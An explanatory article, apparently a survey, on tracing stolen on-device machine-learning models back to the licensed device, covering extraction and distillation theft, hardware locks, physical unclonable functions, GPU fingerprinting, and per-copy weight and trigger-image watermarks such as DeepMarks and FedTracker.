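# Tracing a stolen machine-learning model to the device it came from

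## Tracing a stolen model and preventing the theft

Post-theft traceability is the ability to identify the device or licensed copy that a stolen or redistributed machine-learning model came from. The need for it grew as companies moved models from their own servers to phones, cameras, vehicles and medical instruments. A model on a device works without a network connection and keeps the user's data local, but its owner cannot supervise the people who have the device. Methods for proving who owns a stolen model came first. In *DeepMarks*, Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) then proposed what they called the first method for giving each recipient of a neural network a differently marked copy. In *PDF*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to individual hardware devices and distinguished "post-theft traceability" from the older goal of preventing theft.

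Suppose a maker of inspection software trains an image classifier that finds flaws in metal castings, and licenses it to 10,000 cameras in the factories of several hundred customers. A year later a rival starts selling a camera whose classifier gives the same verdicts on the same castings, mistakes included. The maker has four questions:

- Can someone take the model out of a camera?
- Is the rival's model the maker's own, or derived from it?
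- Which of the 10,000 cameras did it come from?
- Who took it?

Tracing a stolen model can identify the camera it came from, but not the person who took it. Operators, maintenance contractors and anyone with a key to the building may have had access to a camera on a factory floor. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) claims only that a match lets the owner narrow the investigation to one deployment, then revoke its access, change its credentials or inspect the site. Even this is harder than proving ownership. *From Compression to Accountability* (2026), which deals with leaked training data rather than leaked models, likewise treats identifying the responsible authorised user as the harder problem.

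### Weights, logits, teachers and students

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The weights and the layout of the network (its architecture) together determine what the model computes, so anyone who has both has the model.

For each image, a classifier first computes logits, one raw score per class. An image of a casting might score 4.1 for "sound", 1.3 for "scratched" and −0.6 for "cracked". The softmax formula then raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of about 93%, 6% and 1%.

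Distillation means training a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Engineers routinely use it for legitimate purposes, to fit the abilities of a large model onto a small device. Logits are useful for training the student because they contain the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers as well as the right one. For example, they can show that a casting looks more like a scratched one than a cracked one. A thief can use logits to train a student in the same way.

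### Where prevention stops

Encryption scrambles the stored weights, so a copied file is useless without the key. But the processor can only compute with unencrypted weights, so the device usually decrypts the model before classifying anything and then holds the weights in memory. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 41% stored the model without protection. The rest encrypted theirs, but the researchers still extracted the model from 66% of those apps by running them and reading memory with deliberately simple tools. A few owners had encrypted the file several times, but the unencrypted weights still appeared in memory.

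The evidence since then is mixed. In a pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), an earlier memory-reading method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some came out without the description of inputs and outputs that a user needs, and some apps used decryption routines that the method did not recognise. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers and reports that memory reading and side-channel attacks (which infer a model from signals such as timing or power use) often work on a test bench but fail on real apps. The review also cites a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps. So encryption makes theft harder, but how much harder varies a good deal from app to app. If every camera decrypts the same weights, however, nothing in a stolen copy shows which camera it came from.

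A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a region of the processor that the device's other software cannot read. Enclaves have little memory, so many designs keep only the critical part of the model inside. One system in the review, TSQP, leaves the compressed weights outside as bare integers and hides the scaling factors needed to interpret them. The attacker then no longer has white-box access, which includes the weights, but only black-box access, which means submitting images and reading the answers. This limits the attacker, but the camera must still output its results, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite work in which attackers cloned a model's behaviour through its interface despite strong protection.

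Access control makes a model refuse to run or give bad answers without a password, licence or secret token. *Deep-Lock* (2020) points out that when a scheme checks the user only once, the unlocked model stays in memory afterwards, where a thief can take it "without much hindrance". It instead builds verification into the network and requires the key at every query. This shuts out a thief who has no key, but not a customer who has one and wants to steal the model.

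Locking a model to a chip goes further, since the key comes from the hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) scrambles the weights with a value derived from a device's physical behaviour, and the authorised device unscrambles them as it computes. *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to work only when a pattern generated from the right hardware accompanies the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the model scored 94.13% with the pattern and 6.02% without it, which is worse than guessing. An attacker who knew of the lock and searched for a working pattern could defeat the first version. Yang and colleagues then trained the model on noisy images to resist such searches, and the attack recovered only 9.25% accuracy.

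That is an excellent result against someone who steals the file, but Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the chip. Clifford and colleagues also exclude attackers with physical access to authorised hardware, and they state that their locks do not prevent model extraction, although extraction would take the attacker considerable resources.

In the camera example, the most likely thief has a camera. That camera is a licensed device, so it supplies the key, the enclave and the hardware pattern, and it gives correct answers as the maker intended. Lyu and colleagues object that one lock, which works by scrambling the inputs, offers no protection once an authorised user has unlocked the model. The objection also applies to the other measures. After unlocking, however, encryption and one-time checks expose the weights, while a sound enclave or a check at every query may expose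 only the outputs.

A lock does not necessarily identify the device it sits on. Clifford and colleagues tried one hardware key that counts the clock cycles a graphics chip needs for a run of additions. The RTX 2080Ti and the RTX 8000, two different products built on the same chip design, gave the same count. Such a key can keep a model off the wrong type of hardware, but it cannot be used to distinguish between two inspection cameras of the same type. Other keys differ from chip to chip, notably those from a physical unclonable function (a circuit whose response depends on random manufacturing variation). The same method can also provide both control and identification. *Turn Passive to Active* (2023), a survey of access-control methods, lists managing user identities separately from authorisation, but some of the methods in its table do both.

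### Why proof of ownership does not name a camera

An ownership mark, which most papers call a watermark, is the same identifier put in every copy of a model by its owner. It may be a pattern in the weights, or a set of secret images to which the model gives prearranged and otherwise unlikely answers. If the rival's camera gives those answers, the maker has good evidence that the rival's classifier derives from its own.

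Even showing that a model was stolen can be difficult. *DeepTracer* (2025) presents a watermark with a success rate of 100% on the owner's model and 0% on innocent ones, and compares it with older watermarks on models that an attacker has rebuilt from outputs alone. On small images of clothing, with the attacker seeing only the top predicted class, one of the older watermarks scored about 93% after one extraction method and about 5% after another. An owner's ability to show theft with that watermark would therefore depend on which method the thief used.

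Even if the ownership mark is perfect, all 10,000 cameras carry it, so a maker who finds it in the rival's product still can't tell which camera the model was stolen from.

A device mark, which many papers call a fingerprint, differs from one camera to the next. To trace a recovered identifier to a camera, the maker also needs an enrolment registry, the list of which identifier belongs to which camera. A device mark can also serve as evidence of ownership if the match is closer than chance would produce, and Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar designed theirs for both purposes. A mark that only shows ownership can't identify the camera.

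### Three ways out of the camera

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its file. An employee with access to the storage or the update server takes the model, and the rival installs it unchanged. This leaves the best possible evidence, because every weight is intact, along with any mark in the weights or the model's behaviour. If the rival has changed nothing, a checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents) will show that the two files match. Sun and colleagues used checksums to find the same model file in different apps, and the 18 distinct protected models they extracted could affect 347 apps. But identical files match wherever they turn up, so a match doesn't show who passed the file on. An inherent trace (a feature of the weights or behaviour that identifies a model's origin although nobody planted it) doesn't show this either, because if the maker ships 10,000 identical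 copies, they all share it.

A thief who has a camera but no access to the model file has to extract the model from the software, either by reading decrypted weights from memory or by reverse-engineering the compiled program. This recovers the weights but may not preserve their packaging. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe one tool that converted 92.6% of 244 real mobile models into a different software format, and another that uses machine learning to rebuild models from compiled code. A checksum can't identify the model after that, but the weights should still be close enough to the originals for the maker to compare them. A mark in the weights also has a fair chance of identifying the model if it can withstand conversion and any rounding involved.

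Distillation leaves much less evidence of the source device. The thief shows the camera many castings, records its outputs and trains a student model on them. The student may have a different architecture and contains none of the teacher's weights, so a mark that existed only in those weights is lost. To trace a student, the maker must have put the device mark into the outputs so that the student learns it along with the task. Lyu and colleagues attempt this by adding a small device-specific pattern to the logits.

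Prevention therefore affects the evidence even when it fails to stop the theft. Good encryption and an enclave make copying and extraction harder, so a determined thief turns to distillation, which leaves the least evidence to trace. An owner who plans to trace a stolen model has to choose the mark with distillation in mind.

The maker also needs some access to the suspect model. In white-box recovery, which DeepMarks uses, the maker reads the mark from the weights. In black-box recovery, the maker can only send images to the rival's camera and study its outputs. A sensible rival will have encrypted its own product, which keeps the maker from reading the weights, so white-box recovery may depend on a court order or the rival's cooperation.

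### What tracing cannot do

Yang and colleagues rightly call watermarks and fingerprints "purely reactive", because tracing can begin only after a theft. By the time the maker has identified the camera the model came from, the rival may have been selling for a year, and nobody can recall every copy of the file. A lock that makes a stolen model no more accurate than guessing works from the first day, whoever the thief is.

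Tracing is also impossible without access to the suspect model, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. If a thief runs the classifier inside its own plant and never sells it, the maker has nothing to examine.

The remaining benefit is deterrence, which depends on who is considering the theft. A customer with a contract, a deposit and a reputation to lose will hesitate if it believes that a leaked copy would be traced to its own cameras. A buyer who acquired one camera through a shell company, or someone who expects to be out of reach of any court, has little reason to care. These arguments about incentives should carry limited weight without figures on how thieves respond to marked models.

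Researchers have put far more work into preventing the theft of models that run on devices than into tracing stolen ones. Tsiatsikas and colleagues sort the defences they reviewed into five categories (splitting the model, access control, obfuscation and two kinds of work on enclaves), and tracing is not among them. Lyu and colleagues, in *PDF*, present tracing as one layer to combine with existing defences. That seems right, since an owner should usually put good prevention ahead of good tracing, then add tracing in case a licensee leaks the model.

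### What a tracing mechanism must guarantee

To be worth adding, the mechanism has to meet several demands at once:

- The marked model performs as well as the unmarked one.
- No two devices carry the same identifier.
- There are enough identifiers for every device, with room for later ones.
- The mark survives later changes to the model, such as further training (fine-tuning) or the removal of minor weights (pruning).
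- The false accusation rate, meaning the probability that the procedure names a device that did not leak the model, stays below a stated bound.
- Licensees who combine their copies (collusion) can neither erase every trace of themselves nor incriminate an innocent device.
- Nobody, the maker included, can forge a mark that points to a chosen device.
- An outsider can check the result without taking the maker's word for it.

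The first six correspond to entries in Chen and colleagues' 2018 table of requirements. Resistance to forgery and checking by an outsider are not in that table, but they matter once a customer denies the maker's accusation. Both also conflict with common practice. Chen and colleagues want a mark that no unauthorised person can detect, and Lyu and colleagues keep the registry strictly internal and let only the owner carry out the trace. This secrecy makes a mark harder to remove, but it leaves the accused customer with nothing to examine.

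Tracing also becomes harder as the number of devices grows. Ten thousand cameras need identifiers of at least 14 binary digits, since 13 digits give only 8,192 combinations. The identifiers also need extra digits so that a few misread digits do not cause one camera to be mistaken for another. Chen and colleagues ran their main tests with 31 users, and their procedure identified colluders without error when five or fewer pooled their copies.

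## Giving each device an identity

The maker can assign each camera a made-up identifier, or it can identify each camera by measuring a physical property that varies from chip to chip. The choice affects how many cameras the maker can tell apart and how easily a thief can learn a camera's identifier.

### Assigned codes

The maker can easily assign codes by drawing a random string of bits for each camera, checking that no other camera has it, and recording it in the enrolment registry. Since the maker chooses the codes, it can make them different enough to allow for misread bits and design them to account for collusion. If the mark sits in the weights, the maker can add it before shipping, and the camera never needs a separate copy of the code.

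The camera does need a copy if it must mark its outputs as it runs. *Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs) and Secure Processors* (Devadas, 2009) describes the traditional way to give a chip its own secret. The manufacturer puts a unique key in memory that keeps its contents without power, and the chip proves its identity by signing a random number with that key.

A thief who has the chip can attack the memory where its key is stored. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) lists focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that could extract such keys. Circuits that detect tampering offer some protection, but Herder and Devadas (2014) point out that these circuits need constant power. Herder and Devadas recommend a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives the secret from the chip's physical characteristics instead of storing it.

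### How two oscillators produce a bit

One common type of PUF uses ring oscillators. A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters, which are logic gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Because the number is odd, the signal comes back reversed after each trip round the loop, so the output keeps switching. The switching speed depends on how quickly the gates and wires carry the signal.

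The PUF produces its response as follows:

1. The designer puts two oscillators with the same layout on the chip.
2. The chip runs both for a fixed time, and a counter on each one counts how often its output rises from 0 to 1.
3. The response bit is 1 if the first counter has the higher count, and 0 otherwise.
4. Other pairs of oscillators supply the remaining bits.

Suppose the first oscillator runs at 456 MHz and the second at 452 MHz. After 100 microseconds the counters show 45,600 and 45,200, so the bit is 1. On another chip of the same design, the second oscillator may be the faster one, which makes the bit 0. The difference comes from tiny manufacturing irregularities that even the manufacturer cannot control.

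In *Large Scale RO PUF Analysis over Slice Type, Evaluation Time and Temperature*, Hesselbarth, Wilde and colleagues measured 6,592 ring oscillators on each of 217 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the buyer can configure. Oscillators with the same layout on the same chip varied in frequency by about 1% (standard deviation). Repeated measurements of one oscillator varied by only about 0.013%, so comparing most pairs should give the same bit every time. Whole chips differed in speed by nearly 5%, but comparing two oscillators on the same chip cancels that difference.

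There is also good evidence that the responses are distinctive. In *PUFs*, Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues tested five types of PUF on 96 custom-made chips. The responses of any two ring-oscillator PUFs differed in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would.

### Why some bits flip

Heat changes the frequencies of both oscillators in a pair, but not equally. Suppose the slower one is 400 kHz behind at 25°C and gains 10 kHz on the other with every degree. It catches up at 65°C, and above that temperature the bit flips. Bits are most likely to flip in pairs whose frequencies start close together.

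Hesselbarth and colleagues turned this into an estimate of the share of bits that flip:

P = (1/π) × arctan(ΔT × s_θ / s_f)

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, s_θ is the standard deviation of the oscillators' sensitivity to temperature, and s_f is the standard deviation of their frequencies. For the layout with the most errors, s_θ was about 9 kHz per degree and s_f about 4,900 kHz, so the formula gives 3.5% for a change of 60°C and 5.8% for 100°C. Both figures are extrapolations, because the temperature tests only covered 5°C to 55°C.

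Changes in supply voltage can also reverse a close pair. Ageing can too, because it slows transistors at different rates. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found between 1% and 5% of bits flipping on the same chip. Katzenbeisser and colleagues measured error rates below 10% for ring oscillators in all their tests, which ranged from −40°C to 85°C and varied the voltage by ±10%.

A 5% error rate per bit is manageable but too high to ignore, because a 14-bit identifier then has a 51% chance of containing at least one wrong bit.

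### How many devices a response can distinguish

A 10-bit response has 1,024 possible values but usually can't distinguish 1,024 devices. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a 10-bit PUF with only about eight bits of real variation, enough for 2⁸ = 256 identities. Bias and correlation account for much of the loss.

A biased bit comes out the same on most chips. Hesselbarth and colleagues found that oscillators next to the clock wiring ran about 20 MHz slower than others, whereas ordinary variation within a chip was under 5 MHz. If a designer pairs one of these slow oscillators with one elsewhere, the second will be faster on nearly every chip, so the resulting bit is very reliable but almost useless for telling cameras apart.

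Correlation means that some bits help to predict others. If oscillator A is faster than B, and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C, so the third comparison adds no information. Katzenbeisser and colleagues compared all 32,640 pairs of 256 oscillators, and a compression program shrank the responses to 77% of their length. The true variation must be much lower than 77%, because there are only 256! ways to rank 256 oscillators by speed, which amounts to about 1,684 bits however many pairs the designer compares. Giving every pair its own two oscillators avoids this overlap.

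Even 256 usable identities are not enough for 256 cameras, because chance determines each chip's response. If all 256 are equally likely, a batch of 20 cameras will more often than not contain two with the same identity. A maker that assigns codes can give all 256 cameras different ones. For 10,000 cameras, 14 assigned bits are enough to avoid duplicates, but a PUF needs about 36 bits of real variation to keep the chance of any duplicate below one in 1,000. With eight useful bits in every ten, the response must be 45 bits long, before any allowance for flipped bits. The maker could use a shorter response by checking for duplicates when it registers each camera and reading a different set of oscillators if it finds one.

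### The Zynq-7020 prototype

In *PDF*, Lyu and colleagues only simulated their PUF. For *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting*, also from 2026, they built one on a Xilinx Zynq-7020, a mid-range FPGA. The PUF produces 1,024 bits in parallel, with two oscillators and two counters for each bit. The circuit uses 68.1% of the chip's lookup tables (36,210 of 53,200), which are the small memories that an FPGA uses to build its logic. That would leave less than a third of them for a classifier on the same chip.

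That figure overstates what a product would need. It includes debugging circuits, and Lyu and colleagues wanted many bits for their experiments, whereas a camera might need only 50. A designer can also save space by reading the oscillators one at a time. Hesselbarth and colleagues describe this as common practice, since it keeps the oscillators from disturbing one another and the chip from heating up. The best measuring time on their chips was about 71 microseconds per oscillator. At that speed, reading the 100 oscillators behind a 50-bit response would take about 7 milliseconds, which a camera could easily spare at startup.

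The evidence on identity is weaker. Lyu and colleagues took one chip's 1,024-bit response, measured at 25°C and 1.0 volt, and cut it into pieces that stood in for separate devices. The response is long enough for 51 identities of 20 bits or 20 of 50 bits. As they acknowledge, this does not measure how responses differ between chips. Hesselbarth and colleagues point out the same limitation in earlier research that put several copies of a physical unclonable function (PUF) on one chip.

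The objection matters because testing pieces of one chip can hide bias. The pieces come from different parts of the chip, so a slow oscillator beside the clock wiring affects only one of them. In a real product, that oscillator would be slow in every camera, and all the responses would tend to agree at that bit. The prototype may therefore make identities look more distinct than they would be in 10,000 cameras. Measurements by Katzenbeisser and colleagues make it likely that a careful design can distinguish chips, but this design still needs to be tested on many chips.

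### Enrolment and what the hardware adds

To enrol a camera, the maker switches it on and reads its response, preferably several times. The maker should discard bits that flip often and bits that come out the same on most cameras, then record the rest in the registry beside the camera's serial number. When the camera is in use, it regenerates the response and works it into the model's outputs. If a suspicious copy of the model turns up, the maker recovers a string of bits from it and looks for the closest entry in the registry.

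This procedure would work just as well with assigned codes, which would not have a PUF's bit errors. In the simulations for *PDF*, Lyu and colleagues generated random keys on a computer, flipped 5% of the bits to imitate a PUF, and traced the student models without any PUF hardware.

With this hardware, the camera doesn't need to store the key, so a thief who copies the camera's memory won't find it there. To get the key, a thief who opens the camera has to observe the circuit while it is running. Katzenbeisser and colleagues warn that designers usually still have to protect the PUF's connections and error-correcting circuits from such observation.

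That advantage is limited because the registry holds a reference copy of every response. Anyone who steals the registry learns all 10,000 identifiers. They could then try to remove a camera's mark from its outputs, or forge one to frame another customer. Lyu and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the registry, so the scheme's security depends on keeping it secret. A PUF removes the copy of the key stored on each camera, but it still needs a secret registry, as assigned codes do.

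A PUF can also make tracing harder. Its response comes from the chip, so a thief who copies the weights to other hardware doesn't copy the response. If the camera adds its mark only while running, the copied model has no mark. An assigned code in the weights would be copied with them. The maker could put the PUF response into the weights before shipping, but the response would then be serving as an assigned code.

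A sensible compromise is to assign the codes and use the PUF to protect them. Each camera would store its code encrypted and derive the decryption key from its PUF. The maker could then choose well-separated codes without leaving them readable in memory. But the key would have to be exactly right every time, so the camera would need error correction for flipped bits.

### Attacks that imitate a PUF

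A physical unclonable function (PUF) is "unclonable" in the sense that nobody can deliberately make a second chip with the same pattern of delays, but anyone who knows the response can reproduce it in software. If a PUF has only a few possible responses, an attacker with access to it can read them all and store them in a table.

Some PUFs accept a very large number of inputs, called challenges, and give a response to each. An attacker cannot record every response, but may be able to train a machine-learning model on a sample and predict the rest. This works well on arbiter PUFs, in which a signal races along two paths and the challenge sets the switches along them. The delays along each path add up, so similar challenges tend to produce predictable responses. On the 96 chips that Katzenbeisser and colleagues tested, arbiter responses compressed to about half their length. Designers can make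 the attack harder by passing the responses through a cryptographic function.

An inspection camera that uses one fixed response and never reveals it directly gives an attacker no sample responses to learn from. But its secret is also much smaller, and an attacker who reads the response once can imitate the camera.

### Recognising individual graphics processors

An owner that licenses a model to run in a customer's data centre can't add ring oscillators to the customer's graphics processors (GPUs), but may be able to tell the GPUs apart by their existing differences. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes how a website can do this by running demanding work on selected parts of a visitor's GPU and timing it.

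Tee and Happel tried to re-identify 24 Nvidia H200s, which are data-centre GPUs, as part of a method for checking where AI chips are located. Their program makes the GPU's processors race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms the fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the delays in the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. This prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer.

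Each GPU ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, eight times for enrolment and two for testing. Matching one test run to the closest enrolled fingerprint identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

The result is promising, but the sample was small. Tee and Happel say that the method still needs tests on more GPUs, at different temperatures and after transport or a restart. They also have not ruled out that an attacker could simulate a GPU quickly enough to fake its answer. Every GPU in the test was already enrolled, so the accuracy figures don't measure how often the method would mistake an unknown GPU for a known one.

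Other 2026 results are more limited. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports perfect separation of two GPUs of the same model. Their average memory delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern of delays across their processors differed. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that a similar pattern hardly changed under heavy load, but it compared only two GPUs, of different models. Rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic are less useful here, since *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) treats them as evidence of the GPU's model and not of the individual unit.

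All these timing methods need access to the GPU while it is running, and a stolen model file contains no record of the GPU's timings. To trace a model this way, the owner would have to convert the noisy measurements into a stable identifier and put it into the model or its outputs. Tee and Happel do not attempt this.

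## Marking the weights of each copy

Once each camera has an identifier, the maker can write it into the weights of that camera's copy of the model. All 10,000 copies then classify castings in nearly the same way, but their weights differ slightly.

A network has room for a mark because it usually has far more weights than its task requires. Li, Wang and Barni (2021) point out in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* that this leaves many ways to choose the weights' exact values. They add that a longer mark tends to reduce either the model's accuracy or the mark's resistance to later changes. Most methods write the mark through training, because the maker would struggle to predict how altering weights directly would affect accuracy.

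### Writing two bits into four weights

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. To add a mark, the maker needs a secret table of numbers called a projection matrix, with one row for each bit and one column for each weight. For each row, multiplying every weight by the number in its column and adding the results gives a projection. The row's bit is 1 if the projection is positive and 0 if it is negative.

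Take a model with four weights: 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The matrix has two rows:

- first row: +1, +1, −1, −1
- second row: +1, −1, +1, −1

The first projection is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.1, and the second is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the weights give the bits 01. Suppose this camera's identifier is 11.

The maker adds a penalty to the loss for every projection that isn't on the correct side of zero by a margin of, say, 0.5. The first projection falls short by 0.6 and the second doesn't fall short, so each training step moves the weights in the direction of the first row. After three steps of 0.05, the weights are 0.65, −0.05, 0.15 and −0.05. The projections are now 0.5 and 0.9, which give the bits 11.

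In a real model, training still includes the ordinary loss, which limits changes to the weights that matter most for classifying castings. The other weights therefore change more. A multiplier on the penalty sets the importance of the mark relative to accuracy.

A change of 0.15 is large for a weight of 0.3, but in bigger layers the change is shared among more weights. With 1,000 weights and a row of +1s and −1s, a projection typically starts at about 32 (the square root of 1,000) times the size of one weight. Each weight then has to move by only about 3% of its typical size to bring the projection for one bit to zero. Adding a margin or more bits increases the change needed.

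The margin lets the mark survive later changes. If a thief prunes the four-weight model by setting the two smallest weights to zero, the projections become 0.5 and 0.8 and the bits stay the same. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, but changes unrelated to the secret rows mostly cancel out in the sums. A thief who doesn't know the first row can't easily choose changes that flip the first bit.

The thief may not need to know it to damage the mark. Image classifiers contain many filters, which are groups of weights that each respond to one visual feature. The thief can reorder the filters in a layer without affecting the model's answers, as long as the weights in the next layer are moved to match. If the first and third weights in the example swap places, the first projection becomes 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.65 + 0.05 = −0.5, and the first bit flips. A maker that kept its original model can often undo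 this by matching the stolen model's filters to the original's, or it can choose a mark that doesn't depend on their order.

### One code for each user

In DeepMarks, Chen and colleagues average the filters in the marked layer before projecting them, so the order makes no difference.

Each user's code has 31 binary digits, which they selected so that an owner can also trace a model made by averaging several users' copies. To write the code, the owner turns each 0 into −1 and leaves each 1 as +1. It then multiplies each digit by one of 31 vectors that are at right angles to one another, and adds up the results to get a target vector, f. Training uses this loss:

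L = L₀ + γ × MSE(f − Xw)

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, X is the secret projection matrix, w is the list of averaged weights and MSE is the mean squared error. The multiplier γ was 0.1 in the tests. Chen and colleagues retrained a finished model with this loss for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), although five were enough.

To read the code, the owner computes Xw from the suspect model and multiplies it by each of the 31 vectors. Because the vectors are at right angles to each other, each multiplication recovers one digit, which should be close to +1 or −1. DeepMarks counts a digit as 1 only if the result is above 0.85, rather than above 0. The high threshold helps with averaged copies, where digits that differ cancel out, but it also makes the code easier to damage, since a digit that fades from +1 to 0.8 is read as 0.

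Besides the guarantees that any tracing mechanism needs, Chen and colleagues require that an owner can write and read marks quickly, that the method works on different networks, and that it rarely misses an existing mark. They tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The mark did not measurably reduce accuracy, which was 99.72% on MNIST and 92.03% on CIFAR-10 after retraining with a mark, compared with 99.66% and 91.99% after retraining without one.

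The mark also appeared to be very durable. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models with the ordinary loss alone and could still trace groups of up to five colluders without error. On CIFAR-10, they read every code correctly after pruning up to 99.99% of the weights, although the model began to lose accuracy at about 90%.

The pruning result is probably weak evidence that the mark would survive a thief who targets the marked layer. The mark is in the first layer, which in most image classifiers has so few weights that pruning it at that rate would leave at most one. The pruning therefore probably removed weights mainly from other layers. The MNIST result is also doubtful, because averaging the first layer's 32 filters, each with nine weights, leaves only nine numbers, which can't satisfy 31 separate conditions for most codes. Either the mark was in a larger layer or the published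 description omits a step.

DeepMarks also needs a separate round of training for each copy. Chen and colleagues call the extra work negligible, which is fair for their 31 users. At five epochs per copy, marking the models for 10,000 cameras would take 50,000 passes through the training data.

### Adding an ownership mark

*FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) puts an ownership mark and a device mark in the same model. It is designed for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, some participants train the current model on their own data, and a central server averages the results and sends the new model back. Every participant has a complete copy, so any of them could sell it.

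The server writes the ownership mark by training the averaged model to give prearranged answers to a set of noisy patterns. This can easily ruin the model, because the server has no ordinary training images to balance the patterns. When Shao and colleagues applied an earlier method to one network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 87% to 28%. FedTracker avoids this by adding up the changes from all previous rounds to find the direction in which the model has been improving. If a new adjustment goes against that direction, the server removes the conflicting part.

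The server then makes one copy for each participant and writes a different 128-bit device mark into each. It does this in the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers, and leaves those layers unchanged while it writes the ownership mark. The insertion works as follows:

1. The server collects the scale factors from the deeper batch-normalisation layers into one list.
2. It multiplies the list by a secret random matrix that belongs to that participant, which gives one projection per bit.
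3. For each bit it calculates a penalty, max(δ − b × f, 0), where b is the projection, f is +1 or −1 depending on the desired bit, and δ is the margin.
4. It adjusts the scale factors slightly to reduce the total penalty.
5. It repeats the calculation and adjustment until a similarity score passes a threshold or the number of repetitions reaches a limit.

The similarity score adds up the smaller of the margin δ and b × f for every bit. A correct bit adds at most δ, and a wrong bit reduces the score. With a margin of 0.5, the four-weight model above would score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the maximum, against the identifier 11, and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 against 01.

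The stopping threshold matters more here than in DeepMarks, because the insertion has no ordinary loss to protect accuracy. Shao and colleagues do not state the value they used. They also wanted to prevent one copy from matching several participants. A list of M scale factors can hold all K participants' N-bit marks if K × N is at most M, so they require K × N to exceed M. With 50 participants and 128 bits each, the list must have fewer than 6,400 scale factors. This prevents a copy from containing all 50 marks, but not from containing two. The random matrices probably provide more protection, since a copy made for one participant should match only about half of anyone else's bits.

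To trace a leaked model, the server calculates a score for every participant and names the one with the highest. This identified the right participant in every test, across four networks, 10 to 50 participants, and marks of 64 to 512 bits. Shao and colleagues report an accuracy loss of less than one percentage point, but their tables imply a loss of about 1.7 points for one network with 50 participants.

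Counting the matching bits was less reliable than using the score. For one network with 30 participants, counting identified the right one only 23.3% of the time, while the score always did. Shao and colleagues argue that counting discards information about how far each projection is from zero. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why counting worked perfectly on the same network with 50 participants.

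The marks were hard to remove. Neither thirty epochs of fine-tuning nor rounding the weights to 8-bit integers changed the scores much. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Shao and colleagues also pruned the marked layers specifically. In one test, pruning 20% of those layers reduced the model's accuracy from about 90% to 56% but the score only from 0.93 to 0.87, so a thief would ruin the model long before erasing the mark. When an attacker used the same method to write a new random mark over the old one, the scores fell but still identified the right participant for all 50 models.

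The tests in the FedTracker paper did not include reordering the filters. FedTracker reads the scale factors in a fixed order, so reordering the filters should scramble the mark unless the server first restores the original order.

This tracing method has two other weaknesses. Some participant always has the highest score, even if the suspect model did not come from the group, so the server has to check the ownership mark before it traces the leak. Anyone with the weights can also invent a matrix afterwards that produces whatever bits they like. In the four-weight example, reversing the signs in the first row changes the reading from 11 to 01. To convince others of the result, the owner must be able to prove that it chose the matrix before it distributed the copies.

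### Reading the mark from the model's answers

DeepMarks and the device marks in FedTracker need white-box recovery. For black-box recovery, a maker can train each copy to give different outputs for certain images, then run the suspect model on those images. Li and colleagues note that such black-box marks usually reveal only whether a mark is present. The outputs must encode many bits to identify a camera.

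In *Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications*, Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens describe a watermarking method that uses 30 trigger images, one for each bit. They designed it for phones and other devices that the model's owner doesn't control.

The owner first uses an algorithm to divide the model's classes into two groups, one meaning 0 and the other 1, by putting together classes that tend to produce similar logits. On CIFAR-10, it put the vehicles in one group and the animals in the other. The owner then picks two training images from opposite groups, averages their pixels and adjusts the result until the model gives high logits to both images' classes and low logits to the rest. For the inspection camera, this might be a blend of a sound casting and a cracked one that the model scores almost equally as sound and cracked.

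The model is almost evenly split between the two groups on each trigger image, so a little training can push its answer either way. The owner trains each copy to put every trigger image in the group that matches the device's bit for that image. One camera might then classify the blended casting as sound and another as cracked, although both give the same answer for almost all real castings. Thirty bits allow for about 1.07 billion different copies.

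All the copies use the same trigger images, which makes tracing much faster. The maker only has to show 30 images to the rival's camera to read its identifier. If each of the 10,000 cameras had its own set of 30, the maker might have to show 300,000.

Leroux and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
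| Accuracy before marking | 98.4% | 93.2% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy after marking | 98.6% | 91.8% | 77.5% |
| Time to mark one copy | 2 seconds | 8 seconds | 47 seconds |
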